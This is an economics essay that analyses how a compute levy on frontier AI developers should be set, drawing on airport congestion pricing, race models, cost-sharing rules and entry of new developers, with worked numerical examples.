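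A companion paper by Brueckner (2002), *Internalization of Airport Congestion*, extends this to networks with several airports. The right toll on a flight is the cost of the delay it causes multiplied by one minus the airline's share of the airport's flights. If four airlines have equal shares, each should pay three quarters of the cost of the delay its flights cause. Delta operated more than 70 percent of the flights at Atlanta at the time, so it should have paid less than 30 percent of that cost, while an airline with only a few flights there should have paid nearly all of it.

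The evidence is split on whether airlines behave this way. Brueckner found fewer delays at the 25 most congested American airports where a few airlines had most of the flights, after allowing for other causes of delay. Mayer and Sinai found the same pattern in 2003 with data on individual flights. Ater (2012), in *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports*, found that where the main airline had a larger share, busy periods lasted longer and delays were shorter, as if the airline had spread out its flights to avoid delaying itself.

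Joseph Daniel had reached the opposite conclusion in 1995, finding that the main airline at Minneapolis–St Paul bunched its flights more tightly than a company trying to limit its own delays would. Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, repeated the analysis at 27 airports, using minute-by-minute delays on peak days. Their tests mostly rejected the idea that dominant airlines take into account the delays they impose on themselves, and they recommended charging for all delay as if it fell on others.

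One group of studies compares delays between airports, which may also differ in ways the data don't capture. The other compares the timing of flights at a single airport with a simulation, which may be wrong. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, Brueckner calls the question "still hotly debated".

Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?*, explain how both sides could be right in theory. Suppose a large airline cuts ten flights to reduce its own delays. If many small airlines fill all ten slots, the large airline has given up ten flights and its delays remain. It therefore has no reason to consider the delays it causes itself, and it should pay the full toll. If it instead faces one sizeable rival that also suffers from delays, the rival fills only some of the slots. In the simplest version, the rival fills half of them,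 and the large airline should pay three quarters of the cost of delay. This is halfway between the full toll and the half that its own share implies.

The right rate for AI therefore depends on how rivals respond when one developer holds back. In Case A with two developers, when one uses one unit less, the other uses 0.2 units more. A developer that foresees this counts only four fifths of the harm to itself, so its right rate is 3 instead of 2.5. The full rate of 5 would be right only if the rival replaced the whole unit. Full replacement seems unlikely because frontier AI doesn't have many small companies ready to expand within weeks, though companies a few months behind could replace some of the cut.

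Economists also disagree about how costly it is to charge the full toll when airlines already count their own delays. Morrison and Winston (2007), in *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing*, used 2005 data for 74 American airports to calculate that tolls leaving out each airline's delays to itself would have produced net benefits of $2.7 billion a year, and that full tolls would have done only slightly worse. The difference was small because, on their figures, airlines bore only about a third of the delay they caused. But Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, concluded that charging such airlines the full fees would be "a costly mistake". Their model follows queues minute by minute, whereas Morrison and Winston relate delay to the number of flights in each quarter of an hour.

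Morrison and Winston prefer to charge every airline the full toll, partly for political reasons, since small airlines would think it unfair to pay more per flight than the dominant one. A compute levy that charged small developers more per unit would meet the same complaint, probably in a stronger form, because critics already accuse the largest AI companies of wanting rules that protect them from newcomers. But a uniform rate has a drawback when large users already take into account the harm they cause themselves. Brueckner points out that it holds the large airline back too much and the small one too little.

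Market power could lower the right rate further. An airline with little competition already runs fewer peak flights than would be best, because scarce seats keep fares up. Brueckner warns that adding a toll may then do more harm than good. The same concern applies to a developer that keeps its prices high by limiting how much customers can use its models.

The full marginal levy looks like a reasonable approximation for catastrophic risk, where the public bears almost all of the loss and the dispute about airlines hardly matters. The dispute matters much more for delays at the evaluators, where developers bear most of the loss.

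### The race to be first

So far, developers have used compute only for the income it produces itself. In a race, compute also helps a developer finish ahead of its rivals, and part of that gain is their loss. Suppose that in Case A, with four developers, each unit of compute also wins its user business worth 2 that would otherwise have gone to the others. The best total is still 13.3, because the business only moves from one developer to another. Without a levy, however, the total rises from 26.7 to 32, and a levy of 5 reduces it only to 18.7. The right rate is 7, of which 5 is for the harm and 2 is for the business taken from rivals.

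Gan quantifies this motive. Each developer chooses once what share of its compute to put into capability research during the takeoff period. Its stake at the end is the value of its ordinary business plus a chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. With three developers, the prize makes up half of the industry's value. A catastrophe destroys every developer's stake.

A developer that finishes a month earlier gains in two ways. It receives the value of its stake sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of the stake, and it is more likely to win the prize. A month's head start multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start by 2.5. A developer one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35.0 percent chance of winning instead of 33.3 percent, which adds about 2.5 percent to its stake.

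Speed also adds to the hazard. Gan calls the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard the value of a month. If all developers moved together to maximise their joint stakes, they would keep slowing down until a further month was worth only 0.25 percent. A developer acting alone counts just 1/n of the hazard that its own speed adds, and it gives up its better odds if it waits. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

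n × r + k × (n − 1) × p

Here r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and p is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle, and it rises with the number of developers.

| | All developers together | 2 racing | 3 racing | 4 racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle, percent a month | 0.25 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Compute for capability research | 0.06% | 11% | 50% | 95% |
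| Length of the takeoff period, months | 69 | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |

With three developers, the 8.3 percent hurdle is made up of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard each developer leaves to the others, and 7.5 for the contest. The contest therefore accounts for about 94 percent of the gap between the racing hurdle and the coordinated one.

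That 94 percent results mostly from how Gan set up the model. Gan chose k so that three developers would put half of their compute into capability research, as the scenario assumes. Discounting and shared hazard can't fully explain that much research at a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, so the contest has to explain the rest. If k is half as large, developers put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent.

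Real developers might also race because they think the danger is much smaller. If its probability at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard left to others are enough to push research past one half, even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers fall in that range, so a fast race doesn't prove that the prize drives it.

The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and coordination also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the difference disappears. If developers first have to count all the hazard they add, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent, because a developer that counts more of the hazard already gives less weight to winning. The average of the two is 65 percent. When the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75,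 the three figures are 69, 20 and 44 percent.

### A charge for finishing early

Gan doesn't calculate a levy, but the model's equations imply one. At the coordinated pace with three developers, a developer that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25 percent of its stake by having it sooner and 2.5 percent through better odds. It bears a third of the added hazard, which costs it 0.08 percent. The difference, 2.67 percent of its stake, is what a charge would have to take away to make the developer keep to the coordinated pace. For any number of developers, the same calculation gives

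charge per month of earlier arrival = (1 − 1/n) × (r + k × p)

The charge is 2.4 percent with two developers, 2.7 with three, 2.6 with four and 2.5 with five. It changes little because, as more developers enter, the share each one leaves out grows while the prize shrinks relative to the industry's value. For a developer with a $300 billion stake, a charge of 2.67 percent is $8 billion a month.

Only $0.5 billion of the $8 billion charge corrects for shared hazard. This part equals (1 − 1/n) × r, and it is less than a tenth of the total for any number of developers from two to five. A government that fixed the levy at the value safety has at the coordinated pace would charge only this part. The racing hurdle for three developers would then fall from 8.3 to 7.8 percent, so most of the race would remain.

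A levy based on the hazard at the developers' actual pace does much better. Each month of delay is worth far more when they race than at the slow pace, so the levy starts high and falls as they slow down. It would end at the outcome in Gan's case where developers count all the hazard they add. In that case, they put 3.1 percent of compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent. This closes about 61 percent of the gap between racing and coordination, or about 80 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

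The size of the charge is as uncertain as the model behind it. With the calibration for a 25 percent probability, the same formula gives a charge of about 0.5 percent of each developer's stake in a three-developer industry, a fifth of the earlier figure. The hazard accounts for about a third of this lower charge.

Converting a charge per month into one per chip-hour is also hard, because how much time extra compute saves depends on how much a developer already uses. At the racing pace, another percentage point of compute for research saves 0.11 months. At the coordinated pace, developers do so little research that a hundredth of a percentage point saves about 1.4 months. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so a percentage point held over the 69 months of the coordinated pace contains about 400 times as many chip-hours as one held over the 18 months of a race. The same monthly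 charge therefore implies a rate per chip-hour roughly three times as high at the coordinated pace as in a race. The monthly figures measure how strong the motive to race is, but a government couldn't use them directly as prices.

### Losses outside the industry

The coordinated pace in Gan's model is the best one for the developers jointly, but it doesn't account for the losses a catastrophe would cause anyone else. Suppose that three developers bear only a tenth of the total loss. At the coordinated pace, a developer that finishes a month earlier then does harm worth 2.5 percent of its stake instead of 0.25 percent. Harm worth 2.4 percent falls on others, so the developer ignores it. This is nearly the full 2.67 percent charge needed to hold the developer to that pace. If developers bear less than about 9 percent of the loss, the harm to others justifies the entire charge, and a levy based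 on safety alone could keep them at the coordinated pace without a separate charge for the contest.

But a government that counts the public's losses would want developers to go more slowly still. At its preferred pace, another month of delay would again prevent no more loss than it causes, and a levy fixed at that small amount would again fail to stop the race. The charge needed at that pace is still no more than 2.75 percent, because a developer gains only that much by finishing a month earlier. The case for a levy that follows the actual hazard therefore holds whether or not the public's losses are counted. Gan also leaves out the benefits that people outside the industry might get from advanced AI arriving sooner, such as new medicines. Counting those benefits would favour a faster pace.

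### How rivals respond to restraint

In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the coordinated pace, the other two also slow down, unlike the small airlines that fill every empty slot. They reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute because they have less to fear from falling behind. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as a rule binding all three would achieve. But if the prize is smaller or more developers compete for it, rivals can speed up slightly when one developer slows down a little.

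Developers in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a sprint. The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. When one is ahead, it may race to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. A company that breaks away from a tie knows its rival will race after it, which makes the sprint not worth starting if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about losses to society. The charge needed to slow developers may therefore be well below 2.7 percent of their stakes where they can watch each other closely and believe the danger is high.

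## Average-based and marginal-based charges compared

A government can base a compute levy on the harm from the last unit of compute, or it can divide a total, such as a year's harm or a safety budget, by all the compute that developers use. Dividing a total is easier, but it gives the right rate only by coincidence, and in the running example the error grows as more developers enter.

### The four rates

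In Case A with four developers, the developers bear the whole loss in equal shares. If they use 20 billion chip-hours in a year, running down the safety stock costs $10 billion, and one more chip-hour adds $1 to that cost. The government also has a safety budget of $2.5 billion a year, which pays for inspectors.

| Levy | How the government sets the rate | Charge per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full marginal | Harm done by the last unit of compute | $1.00 |
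| Net marginal | The same harm, less the part that the developer bears itself | 75 cents |
| Average | Total harm divided by total compute | 50 cents |
| Cost-recovery | Safety budget divided by total compute | 12.5 cents |

Let D(X) be the yearly loss when total compute is X, D′(X) its slope, and B the budget. The four rates are D′(X), D′(X) × (1 − q/n), D(X)/X and B/X. Faivre and Cen advise setting a corrective rate close to the marginal external cost. The net marginal levy matches that cost because external cost excludes the harm a payer does to itself.

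An "average-based" levy may mean either the average levy or the cost-recovery levy, since both divide a total by compute. Economists who study cost sharing usually mean the average levy. *Tight Guarantees in the Commons* (2024) describes it as a long-established rule under which each user pays the average cost per unit for every unit it uses. A proposal to make developers fund AI safety in proportion to their compute is more likely to be a cost-recovery levy, because a government knows its own budget but can only guess at the total harm. When compute grows, the cost-recovery rate falls, while the average rate rises if each further unit does more harm than the last.

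Road economists use similar terms with a different meaning. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* uses "average cost pricing" to describe a road with no toll, where each driver bears only the average delay.

### What each rate does as developers enter

No published study seems to compare these four rates as the number of developers changes, so the figures below come only from the running example's formulas. The government recalculates each rate at the total developers actually use, and each developer takes the rate as given.

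In Case A, a developer that uses x units gains 10 − x from one more unit and bears x/2 of the resulting harm, so it stops adding units when 10 − x equals the levy plus x/2. With four developers, total compute is 4x and the average levy is a quarter of that, or x. Solving 10 − x = x + x/2 gives 4 units per developer and 16 in total. The table shows total compute under each levy, with the rate in brackets. A rate of 5 is 50 cents per chip-hour.

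| Case A | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net marginal (best total) | 10 (2.5) | 13.3 (5) | 16 (7) |
| Full marginal | 8 (4) | 11.4 (5.7) | 14.5 (7.3) |
| Average | 10 (2.5) | 16 (4) | 22.9 (5.7) |
| Cost-recovery, budget of 25 | 10 (2.5) | 23.9 (1.05) | 50.7 (0.49) |
| No levy | 13.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |

Society's net gain is what the developers gain from compute minus the loss from running down the stock. Levy payments don't affect this total because they only move money from developers to the government.

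| Net gain, Case A | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net marginal | 50 | 66.7 | 80 |
| Full marginal | 48 | 65.3 | 79.3 |
| Average | 50 | 64 | 65.3 |
| Cost-recovery | 50 | 25 | −296 |
| No levy | 44.4 | 0 | −356 |

The full marginal levy keeps compute a little too low, but the loss shrinks as more developers enter. The average levy is exactly right with two developers. With three, it produces a net gain of 59.3 out of a possible 60, slightly better than the full marginal levy's 58.3. With four or more, it does worse than the full marginal levy, and with eight it loses almost a fifth of the possible gain.

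The cost-recovery levy moves away from the right rate much faster. As the industry grows from two developers to eight, the levy falls from 25 cents a chip-hour to 5 cents, while the right rate rises from 25 cents to 70. The levy is right for two developers only because the budget of 25 happens to equal the total harm at the best total. With eight developers, the outcome is not much better than with no levy.

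The net gain of −296 excludes any benefit from spending the budget. If the budget paid for inspectors who reduced the harm done by a given amount of compute, they would have to prevent about 46 percent of the yearly loss to bring the net gain back to zero. The government could also pay the same inspectors out of a better levy. With eight developers, the full marginal levy raises 106, more than four times the budget.

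In Case B, where outsiders bear all the harm, the full marginal levy equals the net marginal levy, and both are exact.

| Case B: total compute | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marginal (best total) | 10 | 13.3 | 16 |
| Average | 13.3 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Cost-recovery, budget of 25 | 17.1 | 37.3 | 77.4 |
| No levy | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The average levy now allows too much compute regardless of the number of developers. The resulting loss is 11 percent of the possible net gain with two developers, 25 percent with four and 44 percent with eight.

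These results change somewhat if developers foresee how their own compute use affects the rate. Under an average levy, a developer that uses more also raises the charge on the units it was already using, so it uses less compute than it would if it ignored this effect. In Case B, total compute with two developers would be 11.4 instead of 13.3. Under cost recovery, a developer that uses more lowers the rate by spreading the same budget over more units, so it has a reason to use more. Two developers in Case A would use 11.9 units instead of 10. Both effects shrink as the number of developers grows, because each developer has less influence on the total.

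### Why the average levy is right with two developers

In Case A, the average levy contains two errors that happen to cancel when there are two developers. At the best total of 10 units, the last unit does 5 of harm. The loss grows with the square of compute, so the average harm per unit is half that, and charging the average makes the levy 2.5 too low. But each developer already takes half of the harm into account, so charging for all of the last unit's harm would make the levy 2.5 too high.

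With more developers, the average harm is still half of the marginal harm, but each developer bears less than half of the marginal harm, so a levy set at the average is too low. At the best total for four developers, the average-based levy would be 3.3, but the right rate is 5. For eight developers, the levy would be 4, but the right rate is 7.

The coincidence depends on how fast the harm grows. If the loss rises with compute to the power m, the average harm is 1/m of the marginal harm, and the average levy is right when 1 − q/n = 1/m. Solving for the number of developers gives

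n = q × m / (m − 1)

In Case A, q is 1 and m is 2, so n is 2. If the loss grew with compute to the power 1.25, the average levy would be right for five developers, because each would ignore four fifths of the harm and the average would be four fifths of the marginal. If developers bear half the loss and it grows with the square of compute, n is 1, so only a monopolist would pay the right rate. If they bear none of it, the errors can never cancel. A government would have to know q and m to tell whether the errors cancel, and if it knew them, it could set the net marginal levy directly.

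The average levy fails in Case B even though developers as a group pay for exactly the harm they do. Each developer pays the average cost, like the drivers on the road without a toll, but one more unit of compute also makes everyone else's compute more harmful, and the developer that adds it isn't charged for that extra harm. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* works through the same problem with shippers who send cargo over a shared link and effectively pay its average cost. They overuse the link, and their total cost is 1,143 units when it could have been 1,136. The waste is small in that network, but the incentive to overuse the link gets stronger as its costs rise more steeply.

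In Case B with four developers, the full marginal levy raises 89, while the loss is 44. Developers could object that they are paying for more harm than they cause. They would be right about the amounts, but their objection is about who should have the money. The government can return the surplus as a fixed payment without weakening the charge.

### When each further unit does less harm

In the running example, each unit of compute does more harm than the one before, so the marginal charge can't be lower than the average one, as *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) shows for shared costs in general. Rising harm per unit is a reasonable assumption for delays at the evaluators, since queues get longer faster as they fill up. *Tight Guarantees in the Commons* treats queues and pollution in the same way.

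It is less obviously right for catastrophic risk. Suppose that every 7 units of compute halve the chance of getting through the year without a serious accident. The first 7 units raise the probability of an accident from zero to 50 percent. The next 7 raise it to 75 percent, which is half as large an increase, so the average harm per unit is higher than the marginal harm. The table shows what happens with four developers if outsiders bear the whole loss.

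| | Accident costs 100: compute | Net gain | Accident costs 300: compute | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 40 | 101.8 | 40 | −94.5 |
| Full marginal | 39.2 | 101.9 | 37.0 | −93.7 |
| Average | 25.6 | 82 | 0 | 0 |

When the accident costs 100, or $10 billion, the average levy does more harm than good. At 40 units of compute an accident is almost certain, so a small cut hardly changes the odds, and the right charge is only 2 cents a chip-hour. The average levy settles at 36 cents, which cuts compute by more than a third but lowers the probability of an accident only from 98 to 92 percent.

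When the accident costs 300, the ranking reverses. The industry as a whole does more harm than good at any size, so the best amount of compute is zero. The full marginal levy is only 7 cents a chip-hour, because the accident is nearly certain whatever any one developer does, so the developers carry on. The average levy starts at 74 cents and rises as they cut back, until no amount of compute is worth the charge and they stop.

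A marginal rate shows whether the last unit is worth having, given all the others, but not whether the whole industry is worth its total harm. The two answers are compatible when each unit does more harm than the last. In this example they aren't, so a government that relied on the marginal levy would also have to compare the industry's total benefit with its total harm. A full marginal levy would have stopped the industry if the government had imposed it at the start, because the first unit of compute does 30 of harm, far more than it is worth to anyone.

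Harm of this shape also reduces the revenue from a marginal levy. *How to split the costs among travellers sharing a ride?* (2021) points out that if an extra passenger costs less in a larger group, charging each passenger only for the cost they add may leave much of the trip unpaid. In the example with an accident costing 100, the full marginal levy raises about 8 against an expected loss of 98. A government that wanted to compensate victims would need most of the money from elsewhere, but this shortfall is not a reason to raise the rate.

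Published models of AI risk disagree about how danger grows with capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard may jump when capability crosses the safety threshold, and it then rises at a constant or decreasing rate. In Gan's model, danger rises at an increasing rate, with three quarters of it in the upper half of the capability range, as it would be if losses grew with the square of capability. Both shapes are assumptions, and both relate danger to capability, whereas setting a levy requires knowing how danger depends on compute. If each further step in capability takes more compute than the last, the harm per unit of compute falls off sooner than the harm per step.

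If harm begins only above a threshold, how the two charges compare depends on the industry's total compute. Suppose compute does no harm up to 20 units, and beyond that the loss is 20 times the square root of the excess.

| Total compute | Marginal harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Just past the threshold, an average levy would be less than half of what it should be, because it spreads the harm over 20 units that caused none. At 100 units, it would be more than 1.5 times the marginal harm. The average is 1.8 in both cases, so a regulator that knew only the average couldn't tell them apart.

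If there are only a few developers, an average levy could come close to the right rate for delays at the evaluators, because the harm grows faster than compute and developers bear most of it. For catastrophic risk, which falls mainly on outsiders, the full marginal levy gives the right charge for the last unit of compute however harm grows with compute, provided the government has separately checked that the total amount of compute is worth its cost.

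### What speaks for dividing a total

The average levy is easier to set accurately, because it needs one estimate of harm, while a marginal levy needs the difference between two. Suppose a panel of experts puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 2 percent with today's compute and at 2.2 percent with 10 percent more compute. If each figure could be off by 0.1 percentage points, the average harm is uncertain by 5 percent. The difference between the figures could be anywhere from zero to 0.4 points, so the marginal harm could be as low as zero or as high as twice the estimate. This gap in accuracy is smaller if the experts err in the same direction both times, because most of the error then cancels out.

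A levy based on a rough estimate of marginal harm may still do better than one based on an exact estimate of average harm. In Case B with eight developers, it does so as long as the regulator's estimate is between 0.5 and 3.5 times the true marginal harm. With two developers, the range is 0.5 to 2 times. An average levy therefore makes sense mainly where marginal harm is very uncertain and total harm is not. Disagreement about what a catastrophe would cost doesn't favour either levy, because a tenfold change in that cost changes both rates tenfold.

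The cost-recovery levy is the only one of the four that needs no estimate of harm, and most of the practical arguments for average-based charges are really arguments for this levy. In *Federal User Fees* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, judges such charges by four criteria: efficiency, equity, whether they bring in enough revenue, and how much work they create for the agency and the payer. Cost recovery does well on revenue and administrative work. The government needs only a budget and a count of chip-hours, and an auditor can check both.

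An average-based charge, which recovers the government's costs, is also easier to defend in court. A 1952 US law lets federal agencies set their own user fees if these are fair and take account of the government's costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest. If a developer challenged a cost-recovery levy, the agency could produce its accounts. To defend a marginal levy, it would have to estimate how much one chip-hour adds to the risk of an event that has never happened. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015) notes that some charges on regulated companies already bring in more than $1 billion a year each, so a safety budget in the billions would be large but not out of proportion to existing charges.

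A marginal levy would probably count legally as a tax, because federal courts look at how a charge works rather than what the statute calls it. Congress would therefore have to pass it. The legal weakness would then mostly disappear, because a tax doesn't need to correspond to any benefit the payer receives, as GAO explains. Faivre and Cen add that tax bills can pass Congress with a simple majority through the budget reconciliation procedure, while most other AI legislation would need more votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

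They also argue that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, that tax authorities know how to audit them, and that even a small company can often comply without hiring a new team. This argument applies to levies in general. All four rates require the same count of chip-hours, so a marginal levy is harder only because its rate is harder to set. The regulator sets the rate, so developers have no extra paperwork.

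The equity principle behind user fees fits AI safety badly. GAO recommends that those who benefit from a service should pay for it. In its example, 60 percent of a programme's benefits go to the public and 40 percent to its users, so the users pay 40 percent of the cost. The public is also the main beneficiary of AI inspections. If the same split applied to a $2.5 billion inspectorate, developers would pay only $1 billion and taxpayers the rest. A corrective levy is based on the harm that developers cause, so the public's share of the benefits does not reduce what developers pay.

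A predictable budget is attractive, but it depends on usage matching the forecast. If the government sets the rate at 12.5 cents, expecting 20 billion chip-hours, and developers use only 16 billion, it collects $2 billion, which is $500 million less than planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* warns that fee income may be more sensitive to the economy than other revenue. It also says that fees that match the cost of each extra service could pay for an agency's expansion when demand rises, but that matching them is hard when demand is irregular. Demand from large training runs is irregular because they arrive in blocks.

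If the government instead recalculates the rate as compute changes, it collects the full budget only while the industry is large enough. In Case A, no rate can raise more than 33 from two developers or more than 17 from one, so a budget of 25 is out of reach if one of them leaves. Even with two developers, a starting rate above 7.5 makes them cut back so much that the recalculated rate is higher still, and compute keeps shrinking until nobody is left to pay.

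Revenue from the average levy exactly equals the total harm, which in Case A rises from 25 with two developers to 131 with eight, so the levy doesn't provide a predictable budget.

### When developers see the risk differently

Charging for harm is also difficult because developers may honestly disagree with the regulator about how dangerous their models are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, find that corrective taxes then fail to produce the best outcome if the regulator can't tell what developers believe.

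Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release a new model to everyone or only to a limited group of users, which the paper calls beta testing. A larger group makes the test more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. In the second, the developer decides whether to release the model widely or withdraw it. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator.

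A regulator can tax the harm by billing the developer after it happens. This works if both sides agree about the risk. Suppose a model could do $100 million of damage, and the regulator thinks the probability is 10 percent while the developer thinks it is 1 percent. The expected bill is $10 million by the regulator's estimate but only $1 million by the developer's, so the developer goes ahead with a release that earns it $5 million. A cap on what a company can pay makes this worse, because the developer ignores any damage beyond the cap.

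A compute levy avoids that mistake because the developer pays in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, and can't lower the bill by being optimistic. But it still relies on the developer to count its own share of the harm correctly. If a chip-hour causes 10 cents of harm and four developers bear all of it equally, the net marginal levy of 7.5 cents assumes each one counts the other 2.5 cents. A developer that believes the harm is only 2 cents counts half a cent, so it should pay 9.5 cents. Guerreiro and colleagues include a correction of this kind in their formula, which is larger for more optimistic developers.

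The regulator can't just ask developers what they believe. A developer that claims to be worried gets a lower rate because it is presumed to be careful already, so every developer has a reason to exaggerate its worry.

For catastrophic risk, this correction is almost zero, because developers bear so little of the loss that it hardly matters whether they estimate it well. But optimism also makes developers test too much. A developer that expects reassuring results also expects a profitable release afterwards, so it values the test more and runs it on too many people. The right tax in the first period has to offset this as well, and the amount again depends on what the developer believes, even if it bears none of the harm. A regulator that doesn't know those beliefs can only set one rate to suit the average developer.

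In the second period, once the results are in, a simple tax does work. The regulator charges nothing if it judges the model worth releasing, and a tax equal to the full price if it does not.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a process with two steps. The regulator first decides whether a model may go straight to the public or must go through a test with a maximum number of users. It then looks at the results and either approves a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know developers' beliefs, because they are all at least as optimistic as it is and so want to test on at least as many people as the limit allows. They therefore all test at the limit. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a company limiting a release to learn about the risks.

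The result applies only to taxes at a flat rate per unit. The paper notes that a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the limit would work just as well. The paper also measures success by the regulator's own view of the risk. If that view is wrong, the limit on users will be wrong too, so the approval process needs an estimate of harm as much as a levy does.

The model does not favour the average levy over the marginal one either. It assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which makes the two rates equal, and it has only one developer, so there is no entry and no race. Disagreement about the risk affects every rate except the cost-recovery levy, which does not price harm and so needs no estimate of it.

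Guerreiro and colleagues report that Joshua Gans, a different economist from Gan, found in 2025 that taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome when several technologies have uncertain side effects. Taxes fail in their own model because of private disagreement about the risk, which Gans's model leaves out. They accept that billing developers for actual damage works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition but not the second, and courts could not enforce payment after a catastrophe. Their approval process controls how many people can use a finished model and does not charge for the compute used to make it, so a government could adopt the process alongside a levy.

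## Whether the levy lets in the right number of developers

A compute levy affects two decisions. A frontier developer decides how many chip-hours to use by comparing the levy with what one more chip-hour earns. A company outside the frontier decides whether to join by comparing a year's profit, after paying the full levy bill, with the cost of becoming a frontier developer. The comparison of the four rates has so far held the number of developers fixed, so it tests the rates only on how much compute each developer uses. A rate that passes that test may still attract too many or too few developers.

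### What the fourth developer earns and what it adds

In Case B of the running example, outsiders bear all the harm. If three developers pay the full marginal levy and a fourth joins, the newcomer uses 3.33 units of compute and earns 5.6 after the levy, or about $560 million a year. Society's net gain rises by 6.7, from 60 to 66.7, which is more than the newcomer earns. Under the average levy, the fourth developer earns 12.5 but adds only 1.0 to society's net gain.

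| Developer that joins | Full marginal: earns | Full marginal: adds | Average: earns | Average: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 12.5 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 12.4 |
| Third | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 5.6 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Fifth | 4.1 | 4.8 | 9.9 | −0.6 |
| Eighth | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 | −1.8 |

These figures come from the running example's formulas and leave out the fixed costs of being a frontier developer, such as paying a research team. If those costs are 6 per developer, or $600 million a year, the best number of developers is four, because the fourth adds 6.7, which is more than its fixed costs, and the fifth adds only 4.8. Under the full marginal levy, the fourth would lose 0.4 a year, so it stays out. This lowers the net gain after fixed costs only slightly, from 42.7 to 42. Under the average levy, seven developers join, and the net gain drops to 4.3, about a tenth of the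 maximum.

A cost-recovery levy encourages entry even more, because each newcomer pays part of a fixed bill that the others would otherwise cover. With a budget of 25, each developer earns 36.4 when there are two and 46.8 when there are eight.

The full marginal levy keeps out the fourth developer because it charges a large newcomer slightly too much. The newcomer's levy bill is 22.2. Its entry increases the harm by 8.4 and raises the levy rate, so the other three developers each cut back from 4 units to 3.33 and together give up benefits worth 12.7. The total loss from its entry is therefore 21.1, which is 1.1 less than the bill. The bill is higher because the newcomer pays the final rate on all its units, although the rate was lower before it entered. With four developers, the newcomer earns five sixths of the net benefit it adds, and with eight it earns nine tenths.

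In Case A, where the developers share the whole loss equally, the fourth developer would earn nothing under the net marginal levy, although it still adds 6.7. By joining, it takes on a quarter of the loss that the other three had been bearing alone. The levy corrects how much compute each developer uses, but the newcomer would need a refund of 6.7 for its profit to match what it adds.

### When one charge per unit is enough

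Economists have argued about this problem since at least the 1970s. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, showed that a tax per unit of output generally can't produce both the right number of firms and firms of the right size.

They assume identical firms, each too small to influence the market price. Each firm has a size at which its average cost is lowest, and new firms enter until nobody makes a profit, which forces every firm to operate at that size. A tax of $1 a unit raises average cost by $1 at every size, so the lowest-cost size stays the same. The tax therefore changes the number of firms but not their size. That is a problem if the harm depends on firms' size as well as on their total output. For example, if a steel furnace gives off a burst of smoke whenever it starts up, ten small steelworks may pollute more than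 five large ones that make the same total amount of steel.

Carlton and Loury's remedy is to add a fixed charge for each firm:

fixed charge = harm that one more firm adds − tax that the firm already pays

If one more firm adds $700 million of harm and pays $500 million in tax, it should also pay an entry fee of $200 million. If it pays the same tax but adds only $400 million of harm, it should get $100 million back. The government can give this rebate as a tax-free allowance, so that a firm has to produce something to collect it. At 50 cents a chip-hour, an allowance of 200 million chip-hours is worth $100 million.

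The fixed charge is zero if the harm depends only on the industry's total output. For a compute levy, this condition holds if dividing the same number of chip-hours among more developers leaves the danger unchanged. Carlton and Loury regard this as a very special case.

Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, replied that they should have taxed pollution rather than output. A tax on smoke covers the smoke from starting a furnace, but a tax on steel does not. If firms are small, a tax on pollution lets in the right number of them without a fixed charge. It also rewards firms for fitting filters.

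A compute levy is more like the tax on steel, because two developers that use the same number of chip-hours pay the same even if one protects its models badly. Spulber's argument therefore doesn't show that a compute levy is enough by itself. It suggests charging directly for the dangers that chip-hours don't measure, and an entry fee is a rough way to do that.

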